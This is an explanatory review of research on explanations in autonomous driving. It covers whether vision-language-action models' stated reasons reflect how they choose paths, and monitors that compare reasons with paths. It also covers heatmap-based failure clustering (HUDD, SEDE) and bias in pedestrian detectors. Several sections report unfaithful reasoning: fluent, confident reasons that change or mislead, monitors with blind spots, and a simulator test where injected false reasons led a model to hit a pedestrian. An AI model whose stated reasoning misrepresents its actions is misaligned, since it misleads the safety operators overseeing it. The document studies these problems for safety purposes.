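Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose the action. On 200 samples, they compared Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning. The paths often improved even where an annotator found that the stated reason had stayed the same or become worse. They then trained a critic to check that each step of the reasoning fits the scene, the previous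 step and the action. They note that a model could pass every check and still compute its path in a way its reasoning doesn't describe.

### Disturbing the camera images

One way to study the connection is to degrade the images and see whether the reason and the path change together. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, did this with Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 recorded driving scenes. They ran each scene once with clean images and once under each of eight disturbances, for about 18,000 runs in total. The disturbances were four levels of noise, two of fog, one darkening and one brightening. They counted a reason as changed if even one word differed, and measured how far the path had moved from the one planned with clean images.

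The path moved by an average of 4.1 metres when the reason stayed the same and 21.8 metres when it changed. The formula appears to combine the deviations at all 64 points of the path into one total. If so, the typical deviation at each point is much smaller, at about half a metre when the reason stayed the same and about 2.7 metres when it changed.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj also treated a changed reason as an alarm, and checked how well it detected deviations of more than 5 metres on the same scale:

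| Disturbance | Reasons that changed | Large deviations detected | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest noise | 18.1% | 78.7% | 4.1% |
| Light fog | 16.9% | 76.5% | 3.7% |
| Heavy fog | 33.8% | 60.0% | 10.2% |
| Darkness | 39.0% | 63.5% | 12.8% |
| Strongest noise | 52.7% | 63.3% | 27.1% |

Across all eight disturbances, the alarm detected 65% of the large path deviations. In the other 35%, about 2,500 runs, the stated reason did not change. The alarm was least reliable under the strongest noise, when a driver would need it most. In a later NVIDIA pilot by Priyadershi and colleagues, part of the stated reason changed in only 48.4% of cases with large deviations.

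The changed reasons were worded as fluently and confidently as the originals. In one example, the model first gave the car directly ahead as its reason for keeping its distance. With noise added to the images, it output that nothing needed attention and that it would keep to its lane.

A car on the road has no clean copy of a foggy image, so it could not use this alarm as it stands. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing the stated reasons from one frame to the next, but they have not tested this. They also describe the link between the stated reason and the path as a correlation. Fog may hide the car ahead and so change both, without either affecting the other.

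They did find that the model planned better when it wrote a reason. Its average error was 11.8% lower than when they cut the text off after one token. This suggests that generating the text is functional, in Foutter and colleagues' sense, but the extra computation might help whatever the text says.

### Changing the words

A more direct test keeps the images the same and replaces the model's stated reason. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran this test in the CARLA simulator for *VLADriveBench*, a study from Uber. They first checked the procedure by removing each model's own reason and putting it back, which changed nothing.

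On an empty city street, Alpamayo 1.5 was given a false reason that mentioned a car in the way, and the distance it planned to cover in the next two seconds fell by 0.39 metres. A false reason about a pedestrian shortened the distance by 0.35 metres, and a reason to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. The effect grew when the simulated car kept driving with the false reason in place. After 5.9 seconds with the false reason about a car in the way, the simulated car was 20 metres behind where it would otherwise have been.

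ORION's text also affected its path, but not through the meaning of the words. One braking text shortened the path by 0.44 metres. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the single word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 0.85 metres. A text with an instruction to accelerate made ORION brake more. Yet ORION's stated intentions matched its actions in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scenario and distance. Close to a hazard, they mostly matched better than Alpamayo 1.5's did. Comparing only statements with actions would therefore have wrongly identified ORION as the more faithful model.

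When a model's stated reasons are faithful, a wrong reason can cause a wrong action. Nguyen and colleagues gave Alpamayo 1.5 the false reason that the road was clear when a pedestrian was near the kerb, and it hit the pedestrian in all four trials. With the pedestrian in the middle of the road, it did so in three out of four. The false reason had no effect when a stopped car blocked the lane, apparently because the car was too obvious in the images. Without the false reason, the model stopped every time.

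Alpamayo 1.5 learned from real video, and the simulator's unfamiliar graphics probably weakened its vision. Nguyen and colleagues therefore expect the text to have less influence on real roads.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran a similar test on recordings of real drives. A model might react to any change of wording, so they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

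Δ = D(path after edit, original path) − D(path after paraphrase, original path)

D is the average distance between corresponding points on two paths. To compare models, Δ is expressed as a share of the shift caused by blanking out the cameras.

For Alpamayo 1.5, edits that changed the meaning moved the path by 14% to 19% of that amount. For AutoVLA and ORION, such edits moved the path by about 3% on average, while deleting the reason or replacing it with dots moved it by about 16%. These two models apparently need some text in the right place but make little use of its content. Alpamayo-R1 fell in between. Rewriting the decision moved its path by 15%, while the other two kinds of edit moved it by about 3% or less.

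Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasons and actions are weakly coupled. That seems to slightly understate the coupling in Alpamayo 1.5. Blanking the cameras hides the whole road, so even a model that followed every edited reason might change its path much less after an edit than after blanking. For example, passing a parked truck on the left instead of the right takes only a small sideways movement.

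Both studies found that the meaning of the stated reasons affects driving more in Alpamayo 1.5 than in Alpamayo-R1, and hardly at all in ORION. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference between the Alpamayo models to reinforcement learning, which NVIDIA's paper describes but the released version of Alpamayo-R1 lacks. If they are right, developers can train a model to act on its stated reasons.

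Manalu and colleagues also edited the images to erase the object named in a reason, then ran the models again. The new reasons no longer mentioned the object, but the planned path did not always follow the new reason. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5's text changed from passing on the right to passing on the left, while its planned path stayed about the same.

In a wider test, *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models, mostly in yes-or-no questions, what affects a car's behaviour in a scene. For example, a green light may be the reason the car is moving, while a parked van is irrelevant. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than chance. Models that answered well were no better at planning a suitable path when the researchers changed the scene in the prompt, so a model's ability to explain a scene is poor evidence that it drives well.

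### Using a mismatch as a warning

A stated reason can be useful even if it did not cause the path. If the sentence describes a lane change but the path goes straight on, one of them is probably wrong, and a monitor can detect the mismatch without a clean copy of the images.

Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, examined 150 pairs of reasons and paths from Alpamayo 1.5. They judged a third of the reasons unreliable, usually because the reason cited something the images did not support, such as a car "ahead" that was in the next lane. Reasons for lane changes were worse than those for routine driving, with only 16 of 42 judged reliable.

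Of the 100 reliable reasons, 26 did not match the path. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. Yu and colleagues then built automatic monitors that use a language model to check whether the path carries out the stated manoeuvre. The best version detected seven of the nine unsafe paths and raised false alarms on 18 of the 91 safe ones. A simple monitor that checked for other road users within two seconds' reach detected four of the unsafe paths and raised 33 false alarms.

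Nine unsafe paths are too few for a precise estimate. The researchers had also removed the unreliable reasons by hand, which isn't possible in a moving car. If a model overlooks a pedestrian, writes that the road is clear and drives on, its reason matches its path, so comparing the two wouldn't reveal the mistake.

The monitors worked better when they measured the path relative to the lane. In one example, the reason was to move left around a rubbish bin on a road that curved right. The path ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's original heading, although the car had moved left within its lane.

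This casts doubt on another of Manalu and colleagues' results. They found that Alpamayo 1.5 went in its stated direction, left or right, in only 71 of 155 cases, about as often as expected by chance. But they judged direction by the side on which the path ended, without allowing for the shape of the road. In some of the 84 apparent contradictions, the model may have moved slightly in its stated direction on a road that curved the other way.

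### Passengers and safety operators

Much less is known about the people who would read these sentences in a car. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021), a survey that predates the models above, separates passengers, who have no driving duties, from auxiliary drivers, who may have to take part in the driving. It cites experiments in which explanations influenced people's trust in automated cars. An explanation should help people match their trust to what the car can do, since with too little trust they may not use it, and with too much they may rely on it in conditions it can't handle.

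The confident wording in the fog tests works against this, because a safety operator who reads that the lane ahead is clear isn't told that the camera can barely see it. The operator could compare the sentence with the view through the windscreen, but that takes attention away from the road. None of the 2026 studies tested whether operators who read such sentences take over sooner, or feel reassured and wait too long.

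## How are explanations used to find malfunctions before anyone is harmed?

A single test of an image network can turn up thousands of errors. An engineer can compute a heatmap for each failing image, but somebody then has to look through all the heatmaps to find what some have in common. This is slow, and a cause that accounts for only a few errors is easy to miss.

Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, had software compare the heatmaps instead. Their method, HUDD (Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs, or deep neural networks), sorts the failing images into clusters that probably share a cause, and the engineer looks at a few images from each. They developed it with IEE, a car sensor supplier. One system IEE was developing classifies the direction of a driver's gaze.

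Few of the simulator images used for this system showed a head turned all the way to one side, so a network that failed whenever a driver looked over their shoulder could still score well overall on the test.

### Grouping failures by their heatmaps

The method has seven steps:

1. Engineers run the network on labelled test images and keep the ones it gets wrong.
2. For each failing image, the software uses layer-wise relevance propagation to score the influence of every unit in the network on the output. This gives one heatmap for each layer, in addition to the usual map of the pixels.
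3. The software rescales the scores in each layer to lie between 0 and 1, and measures the distance between every pair of heatmaps.
4. It puts each image in a cluster of its own, then repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the variation within clusters.
5. Engineers inspect some images from each finished cluster and try to name the shared cause.
6. They collect new, unlabelled images, and the software selects those whose heatmaps are closest to the failing ones.
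7. They label the selected images, add them to the original training set and retrain the network.

The distance between the heatmaps of images a and b in one layer is

d(a, b) = √ Σ [Hₐ(i) − H_b(i)]²

where Hₐ(i) is the rescaled relevance of unit i for image a, and the sum covers all the units in the layer. Suppose a layer has only three units. Image A has scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, image B has 0.8, 0.1 and 0.3, and image C has 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2. The distance from A to B is 0.14 and the distance from A to C is 1.13, so A and B would end up in the same cluster. In AlexNet, an older design that five of the six tested networks followed, one layer's heatmap has 43,264 scores.

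The inner layers are useful because they respond less to irrelevant details such as the background. Splitting the images into more clusters always makes each cluster more uniform, so the software finds the point where further splitting brings little improvement. It does this for every layer and keeps the layer with the tightest clusters.

In the sixth step, each cluster receives about 30% as many new images as it has failing ones. The software then duplicates images at random until all the clusters are the same size. Otherwise, a rare cause of failure would have little effect on the retrained network.

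### What the clusters revealed

In one cluster from the gaze network, the eyelid almost hid the pupil. In others, the gaze was close to the boundary between two directions, such as top centre and top right. Another cluster contained eyes looking straight ahead. None of the network's eight possible outputs meant "straight ahead", so it could not have labelled these images correctly.

Fahmy, Pastore and Briand (2022) explain in *HUDD*, a shorter paper on the software, that the causes call for different remedies. Retraining can help if the training set has too few examples of something, such as a face turned left with the eyes looking right. For borderline angles, the manufacturer might also add a second camera in another position. Retraining cannot supply the missing "straight ahead" output, so engineers have to add it themselves. Some clusters revealed unrealistic images, which require fixing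 the simulator.

Fahmy and colleagues tested the clusters using the simulator's record of the settings behind each image, such as the angle of the head, rather than anyone's impression of the pictures. They counted a cluster as having a plausible cause if at least one setting varied no more than half as much within the cluster as among all the failing images, and if that setting's average in the cluster was near a value they had marked as a likely source of errors. This was true of 87% of the clusters for the gaze network, 88% for a network that classifies head position, and 57% for one that detects closed eyes.

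The two head-position clusters that failed this check showed faces with visible white teeth, which were absent from the training images. Nobody had put teeth on the list of likely causes, so these clusters may have been the most informative. The paper states that HUDD identified all the distinct causes of error, but this is an overstatement, because the researchers had no complete list of causes to compare with.

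They tested six networks in total, four on simulated images and two on real photographs:

| Task | Failing images | Clusters | Accuracy before | After HUDD | After best simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 5,371 | 16 | 95.95% | 96.23% | 95.80% |
| Closed eyes | 506 | 14 | 88.03% | 94.41% | 92.33% |
| Head position | 1,580 | 17 | 44.07% | 68.13% | 66.73% |
| Facial landmarks | 1,554 | 71 | 44.99% | 75.23% | 73.83% |
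| Traffic signs | 2,317 | 20 | 81.65% | 93.03% | 92.73% |
| Eyeglasses | 838 | 14 | 84.12% | 97.04% | 96.67% |

The landmark network finds 27 points on a face. Its errors form many clusters because the software grouped them separately for seven parts of the face. Engineers who look at five images per cluster would inspect between 1.5% and 23% of the failing images. Computing the clusters took between 40 minutes and 14 hours.

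The last column shows that most of the improvement from retraining came from having more data, which for head position and landmarks included two new face models. The simpler methods added the same number of newly labelled images as HUDD but chose them at random. For head position, they raised accuracy by up to 22.7 percentage points, compared with 24.1 for HUDD. Across the six networks, HUDD's advantage was between 0.3 and 2.1 points. It might be even smaller on fresh images, because the researchers measured accuracy on the same test images whose failures had guided HUDD's selection. The better reason to use HUDD is that it helps engineers identify the causes of failures, which adding random images does not.

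### Turning a cluster into a description

An engineer looking at a cluster of pictures may notice that every head is turned to the left but miss that the light always comes from the same side. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) introduced SEDE, which describes the dangerous conditions as ranges of simulator settings. SEDE first uses HUDD to cluster real photographs that a network got wrong.

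Nobody knows the exact head angle or lighting in an ordinary photograph. SEDE therefore searches for simulator settings that produce images resembling each cluster. An image x belongs to cluster C if

d(x, m) / R ≤ 1

where d is the distance between heatmaps, m is the most central image in the cluster, and R is the distance from m to the image furthest from it. The search works like breeding. The software combines and alters the settings of the best images so far, generates new images, computes their heatmaps and repeats.

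It runs three searches for each cluster. The first finds varied images that belong to the cluster, so that the description does not depend on an accidental similarity such as eye colour. The second looks for images in the cluster that the network gets wrong. For each of these, the third looks for a very similar image that the network gets right. Each pair works much like a counterfactual explanation.

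A rule-learning program then looks for settings that separate the failing images from the correct ones. In one example, its rules predict failure if the head is turned sideways by more than 50 degrees, or if it is turned by more than 13 degrees and tilted by more than 60. These rules are a surrogate model for one small region of the network's behaviour. They leave out any condition that the failing and correct images share, such as all the faces looking upwards, even though the failure may depend on it. SEDE therefore adds the range of each missing setting among the failing images.

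Engineers can use such a description to estimate how often drivers hold their heads at those angles, and therefore how often the hazard will arise, which they cannot do from a set of pictures.

Fahmy and colleagues tried SEDE on one network that locates facial landmarks and two that classify head position. HUDD produced 31 clusters of failing photographs, and the searches succeeded for 26. In one of the other five, the cause may have been jewellery, which the simulator could not draw. SEDE's descriptions are made of simulator settings, so they can only include things the simulator controls.

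For each of the 26 descriptions, the researchers generated 500 new images with settings in the stated ranges. In 25 of the 26 cases, the networks were significantly less accurate on these images than on random simulated ones. One head-position network classified 87% of random images correctly, but only 6% to 80% of the images in the hazardous ranges, depending on the cluster. The tests used simulated images, so they do not directly establish that the networks would fail as often on real photographs taken in the same conditions.

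Retraining provided a test on real photographs. The researchers generated 50 images per cluster from the descriptions, which the simulator could label automatically. For comparison, they used equal numbers of simulated images that HUDD had selected or that they had generated at random:

| Network | Before | After SEDE | After HUDD's selection | After random images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial landmarks | 80.1% | 86.1% | 79.9% | 77.4% |
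| Head position, basic simulator | 51.7% | 56.2% | 45.8% | 44.3% |
| Head position, realistic simulator | 51.0% | 69.7% | 60.7% | 55.6% |

Two of the networks became less accurate with the images HUDD selected, though random images reduced their accuracy more. The researchers attribute this to the basic simulator, whose random images seldom contained the conditions that caused failures, so HUDD had little to choose from. SEDE could search for those conditions and produce them. Its lead over the better alternative was 6 to 10 percentage points, much larger than HUDD's lead in the earlier study.

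The figures are probably optimistic, however. For every method, the researchers retrained a network three times and kept the version that did best on the test photographs, which were also the source of the clusters. The photographs for the head-position test all showed one person, so the results are weak evidence about other drivers. The searches are also slow, taking 80 hours per cluster with the basic simulator and 400 with the realistic one.

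### Whether the heatmaps add anything

HUDD might work simply because images the network gets wrong for the same reason look alike. If so, software could cluster the images by appearance and ignore the failing network. This can be checked because Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, compared 99 pipelines, or sequences of processing steps. Eighteen used relevance heatmaps. Another 72 used features from general-purpose image networks, such as VGG-16, already trained on a large public collection of photographs. Those features contain no information about how the failing network reached its output. The remaining nine used a network that learns to compress images.

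The researchers needed failures with known causes, so they took images that six automotive networks handled correctly and altered them until the networks failed. They blurred or darkened images, added noise, shrank the picture inside a black frame, and covered drivers' faces with masks, hands or glasses. They also added unexpected objects, such as a washing machine, to images of a car's back seat. This gave 29 combinations of network and cause of failure.

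They measured purity, the share of a cluster's images that have the cluster's most common cause, and coverage, the share of causes that engineers could discover from the clusters. A cause counted as covered if it accounted for at least 90% of the images in at least one cluster.

Across all six networks, median purity was 65% for pipelines that used heatmaps or compressed images and 80% for those that used general-purpose networks without further training. The pipeline that Attaoui and colleagues recommend uses VGG-16 and reached 94% purity and 97% coverage.

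One comparison isolates the effect of the heatmaps. The recommended pipeline and the best heatmap pipeline use the same steps after extracting their features, so any difference comes from the features. These are their averages for the gaze, closed-eye and head-position networks:

| Failures | Measure | HUDD heatmaps | VGG-16, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added causes, equally common | Purity | 99% | 100% |
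| | Coverage | 96% | 100% |
| Added causes, some rare | Purity | 85% | 97% |
| | Coverage | 68% | 93% |
| Original failures | Purity | 92% | 87% |
| | Coverage | 91% | 100% |

Clustering images by heatmap did not beat clustering them by appearance overall. Attaoui and colleagues suggest this is because blur, noise and darkness affect the whole picture, while a heatmap shows only which parts mattered. Two blurred faces can have different heatmaps if one has a shadow over the mouth and the other over the eyes. These added causes therefore favoured clustering by appearance.

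The original failures are a fairer test of what heatmaps contribute, because the networks made these errors on unaltered images. Here the heatmaps gave purer clusters but missed some causes. The researchers prefer VGG-16 because missing a cause is worse in safety work than having to interpret a mixed cluster. That seems right for an engineer who can run only one pipeline. But the heatmaps added some information about these failures, and none of the 99 pipelines combined them with features from a general-purpose network. The evidence also covers only three networks, and only causes that the researchers could define from the simulator's settings.

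None of the leading pipelines reliably found causes that accounted for less than 5% of the failing images. The recommended pipeline also produced 174 clusters for the 28 causes it covered in the main test, about six for each. These duplicates are tolerable because an earlier user study by members of the same group found that people could identify the cause from five random images in a cluster. Pipelines that produced only about 20 clusters missed between 31% and 48% of the causes.

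All of this work tests networks in isolation, but whether an error endangers anyone depends on the rest of the car. Attaoui and colleagues point out that mistaking a bag in a child seat for a child causes a false alarm, while misjudging a driver's gaze may hide that the driver isn't watching the road.

### Warnings while the vehicle is moving

Clustering takes place after a test, but an explanation computed on the road might give a few seconds' warning of a failure. ThirdEye, which Andrea Stocco and colleagues introduced in 2022, turns a driving network's attention maps into a confidence score. These maps highlight the parts of the camera image that the network relies on, and an unusual map serves as a warning that the car may be about to fail.

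A monitor of this kind has to detect failures early enough for someone to act, without raising frequent false alarms. Suppose it checks ten images a second and wrongly flags one safe image in 1,000. It would raise a false alarm every 100 seconds on average, or 36 times an hour. Requiring several flags in a row would reduce false alarms, but it would also delay real warnings, and a car at 50 km/h travels almost 14 metres every second.

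An unusual map can also be harmless, for example when the car enters a street with unfamiliar buildings. Conversely, a network that fails to detect a pedestrian may produce the same map as it would for an empty road. The maps that Yang and colleagues used to predict risky plans also took minutes to compute, so a monitor would need a much faster attribution method.

### How much debugging research explains failures

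Finding the cause of a failure is harder in a complete driving system than in a single network, because the system's modules run hundreds or thousands of times during a drive and each action changes what the sensors detect next. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shaw, Pennada and colleagues, 2026) surveyed research on this problem from January 2015 to February 2025. The search returned 6,641 papers, of which the 2,000 most relevant were screened. Only 15 of those dealt with debugging rather than testing.

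Two of the 15 papers list bugs and their fixes. Of the other 13, three (23%) explain, in a way people can follow, why a failure happened and how it spread through the system. Nine locate the fault without explaining the failure in this way, and three of those nine also repair it. The last paper only reduces a test scenario to the vehicles needed to reproduce the failure.

Of the three papers that explain failures, only one uses an attribution method, applying a version of Shapley values to a model that decides when to change lanes. Another explains why an autonomous race car crashed, based on a manual analysis of the vehicle's logs. The third, ACAV, automatically cuts an accident recording down to the critical moments and describes the events in order.

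The low share partly reflects the survey's scope. Shaw and colleagues left out end-to-end planners and general research on explainability, unless it dealt with driving failures. Their 15 papers also don't include HUDD and SEDE, which analyse individual networks rather than whole driving systems.

Developers can sometimes repair a fault without explaining it. One method changes the rules for prioritizing driving functions, such as braking and lane keeping, until the car passes the scenarios it had failed. Shaw and colleagues warn that automated repairs can fit the tests too closely and cause new faults elsewhere. An engineer who knew why the car had failed would have a better idea of which other scenarios to check.

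## Do explanations reveal bias?

*Unveiling the Blind Spots* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on street photographs and found that, on average, they missed 44% of the children and 24% of the adults. The study found this gap by counting errors in each group, without any explanation method. A heatmap of one missed child could not have revealed the gap, though explanations may help to establish why it exists.

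Four of the detectors, such as YOLOX, recognise many kinds of object, and the other four, such as PRNet, are specialised for pedestrians. The 8,311 images came from the public collections CityPersons, EuroCity Persons and BDD100k. Two annotators independently labelled pedestrians as children or adults and as male or female, and an arbitrator settled disagreements. BDD100k already had labels for skin tone. The researchers left out anyone who was less than 50 pixels tall or largely hidden, so the test was easier than detecting pedestrians on a real street. The labels covered 19,524 adults and 591 children, and 2,724 light-skinned people and 789 dark-skinned people.

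For each group, they calculated

miss rate = FN / (TP + FN)

where TP is the number of people detected and FN is the number missed. A person counted as detected if the overlap between the detector's box and the labelled box was more than half of the area the two boxes covered together.

All eight detectors missed children significantly more often than adults, by between 13 and 30 percentage points. The average difference between men and women was only 1.2 points, but it depended on the light. These are the average miss rates in different conditions:

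| Condition | Adults | Children | Men | Women | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 18.8% | 41.3% | 17.2% | 17.3% | 27.3% | 27.2% |
| Night | 37.7% | 63.2% | 33.2% | 36.6% | 47.2% | 44.0% |
| Dry | 17.9% | 39.2% | 16.7% | 16.4% | 25.5% | 25.9% |
| Rain | 29.1% | 50.6% | 27.9% | 25.7% | 45.7% | 44.9% |

At night, six of the eight detectors missed women significantly more often than men. The gap between children and adults also grew, from 22.5 to 25.5 points. According to the abstract, low contrast may also worsen the bias against children, but the averages hardly support this. The gap was 18.3 points in the images with the lowest contrast and 18.1 in those with the highest. It was wider at low contrast for the four general detectors and narrower for three of the four specialised ones.

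Li and colleagues also report that three detectors no longer had a significant age gap in the rain. This is probably because the sample was small. The percentages are consistent with a total of just 20 children in the rainy images, and with so few, even a large gap can fail a significance test. PRNet's gap was 20.4 percentage points in dry weather and 21.7 in the rain.

### Conflicting figures on skin tone

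On average, the detectors missed light-skinned people 0.4 points more often than dark-skinned people, but this average combines opposite results. All four general detectors missed light-skinned people more often, by 1.4 to 3.9 points, and three of these gaps were significant. Three of the specialised detectors missed dark-skinned people more often, by 1.4 to 3.4 points, but none of those gaps was significant.

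The International Transport Forum states in its 2025 report that the study found a 20% higher undetected proportion for children than for adults. The gap is 20 percentage points, which means that the detectors missed children about 85% more often. The Forum also states that in certain conditions, such as at night, the undetected proportion was 4% to 8% higher for people with dark skin. The latest version of the paper does not support this. At night, the four general detectors missed light-skinned people more often, by 3.9 to 8.3 percentage points. The average miss rate for dark-skinned people did not exceed the rate for light-skinned people by more than 0.6 points in any condition.

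The Forum cited an April 2024 revision, which Li and colleagues had retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*. The Forum may have copied figures that later changed, or misread the direction of the gap. An early version of the paper is itself confusing because it lists skin tone among the significant biases and then describes the difference as small.

It is still unclear whether skin tone affects detection. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a test of another set of eight detectors, cites earlier research that found higher miss rates for people with darker skin. Li and colleagues' result is also based on a single image collection with fewer than 800 dark-skinned people.

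### Why a detector might miss children

Li and colleagues suspect that size is part of the reason. Children tended to have smaller boxes in the images than adults, and missed pedestrians tended to have smaller boxes than detected ones. An auditor can test this explanation by comparing children and adults of the same height in pixels. Take these invented results:

| Height in image | Adults | Adults missed | Children | Children missed |
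|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 200 | 50% | 80 | 50% |
| Large | 800 | 10% | 20 | 10% |
| All | 1,000 | 18% | 100 | 42% |

Here the detector detects children and adults of equal size equally well, and the overall 24-point gap arises because most of the children are small in the image. If a gap remained within each row, the auditor would have to look for another cause. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* uses this approach to check whether differences between groups persist at the same height. It also examines how hiding individual joints, such as the hips or ankles, affects detection, because a detector may depend on a part of the body that parked cars often hide.

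Finding that size explains the gap would not make the detector safe for children. A child 1.1 metres tall and 32 metres away takes up as many pixels as an adult 1.7 metres tall and 50 metres away. A detector that treats them alike gives the car 18 metres less to stop for the child.

Another possible cause is a shortage of children in the training data. Li and colleagues randomly discarded up to 80% of the adults from their test data and found that the gap remained. Discarding adults at random does not change how often a detector misses the rest, so this result is not evidence about the training data. To test this explanation, engineers would have to retrain a detector with more pictures of children and measure the gap again.

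Poor lighting and contrast are easier to investigate. An engineer can brighten an image in which the detector missed a child and run the detector again, which amounts to searching for a counterfactual explanation. Li and colleagues suggest brightening images as a remedy, but they did not test it.

A detector might also rely on a spurious correlation. Suppose nearly all the children in the training images are holding an adult's hand. The detector could learn to use the adult as evidence for the child, and then miss a child who runs into the road alone. A heatmap that highlighted the adult would give an engineer a reason to edit the adult out of the image and test the detector again.

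Bias can also affect a pedestrian whom the car has detected. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) tests language models, including some that also process images, on decisions about yielding to pedestrians. Human drivers have known racial and gender biases in these decisions, and according to the paper's title, the models can inherit them. An auditor could look for such a bias by changing only the pedestrian's race or gender in a scene and checking whether the decision changes. This test would provide stronger evidence than the model's stated reason, which may have little to do with its decision.

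### Bias towards places and weather

A system can also perform badly for everyone in some conditions, which is a different problem from bias against a group. In Li and colleagues' study, rain raised the detectors' miss rate by about 11 percentage points for both adults and children, so the gap between the two groups did not change. Darkness raised the miss rate and also changed the gap. An auditor can separate these effects by comparing different groups in the same conditions, and then the same group in different conditions.

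The specialised detectors missed between 43% and 65% of the people with skin-tone labels, all of whom appeared in BDD100k. The general detectors missed 3% to 8% of the same people. The specialised detectors did badly with both light-skinned and dark-skinned people, so it is more likely that they were poorly suited to BDD100k's streets or cameras than biased by skin tone, although Li and colleagues did not investigate this.

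The International Transport Forum doubts that a vehicle trained on American highways would drive as safely in India, where driving habits and roads differ. Error counts can confirm such a problem only after someone has collected and labelled images from the new place. An explanation might reveal the problem earlier. If heatmaps show, for example, that a lane-keeping model relies on yellow centre lines, an engineer can expect trouble in countries where the lines are white.

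### A shortcut that heatmaps can show

The clearest evidence on whether heatmaps expose spurious correlations comes from medicine. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) deliberately trained faulty models. One model was to sort X-rays of hands into five categories of bone age, and they added a hospital tag to the images in the "pre-puberty" category. The tag has no bearing on bone age, but the model could use it to identify the category.

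They then checked that the model had learned the shortcut:

score = P(output becomes "pre-puberty" when the tag is added | output was another category)

A model counted as faulty if the score was above 0.85, and as normal if the score was below 0.1 for every category and every artificial signal tested.

When the researchers computed heatmaps for tagged images, the faulty model's maps highlighted the tag. They compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag, using a measure of visual similarity on which 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. The four attribution methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 on the hand X-rays. An engineer who saw these maps would have good reason to suspect that the model relied on the tag, just as a map highlighting the trees behind a stop sign would give reason to suspect that a model relied on the trees.

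However, the maps often highlighted the tag even when the model ignored it. The table gives the similarity to the ideal map for two of the methods:

| Task | Gradient, faulty model | Gradient, normal model | Integrated Gradients, faulty model | Integrated Gradients, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee arthritis | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

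For dog breeds, the gradient maps matched the tag slightly better when the model did not use the tag. A highlighted tag or tree is therefore a reason to test further, not proof of a fault. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed the fault with a score that tests for it more directly and needs no heatmap. For the stop-sign classifier, an engineer could paste trees into pictures of other objects and count how many the classifier then labels "stop sign".

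### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

An engineer can run that test only after thinking of the tag. Adebayo and colleagues therefore also examined the case where the engineer doesn't know about the shortcut and has only images without it. They compared heatmaps from the faulty model and a normal model for the same untagged images, and concluded that the methods did not reliably reveal the fault.

The similarity scores are harder to interpret than this conclusion suggests. For three of the four methods, the similarity between the two models' maps was 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak on the researchers' scale. The maps differed, but maps from two normal models might also differ, and a difference would not point anyone to a tag that isn't in the picture.

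The methods did worst with a blurred background, which has no distinct object to highlight. Even researchers who were looking for a model's reliance on the blur struggled to show it with these methods. Road images can contain similar artefacts. A participant in the International Transport Forum's roundtable said that removing faces and number plates from images for privacy had led to biased performance on them, because the edited images differed from the training data. The Forum suggests replacing such details with realistic random ones instead of deleting them.

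To find out whether people could use the explanations, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, to assess a dog-breed classifier. They warned one group about possible spurious signals and gave the other no warning. Some participants saw only the model's predictions. Others also saw one of three kinds of explanation:

- SmoothGrad, a gradient heatmap designed to be less noisy.
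- Influential examples, a ranking of the training images that most affected the prediction.
- TCAV, a measure of how far the output depends on a concept that the user has defined in advance, such as a tag.

Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
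|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only participants who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. Without the warning, heatmaps lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to a neutral 3 and left the normal model's rating at 4. The heatmaps seem to have helped a little, but a neutral rating would not keep a faulty model off the road.

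The LIME explanations in the husky experiment seemed to help more, since they cut the number of students who trusted the faulty classifier by more than half. But the classifier's shortcut was easy to see in the pictures.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective even for unknown shortcuts. Like their study, it compares explanations from models with and without a shortcut, but uses a score that allows a fair comparison between different types of explanation. An engineer with a single driving model has no fault-free version to compare it with, so the paper is better evidence that explanations contain traces of a shortcut than that an engineer would notice them.

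To check a suspected shortcut that is visible, Adebayo and colleagues advise computing heatmaps on images that contain the suspected object, for the output that the object is thought to make more likely. The engineer needs a suspicion to start from, which can come from error counts by group or from the clusters of failures that HUDD produces.

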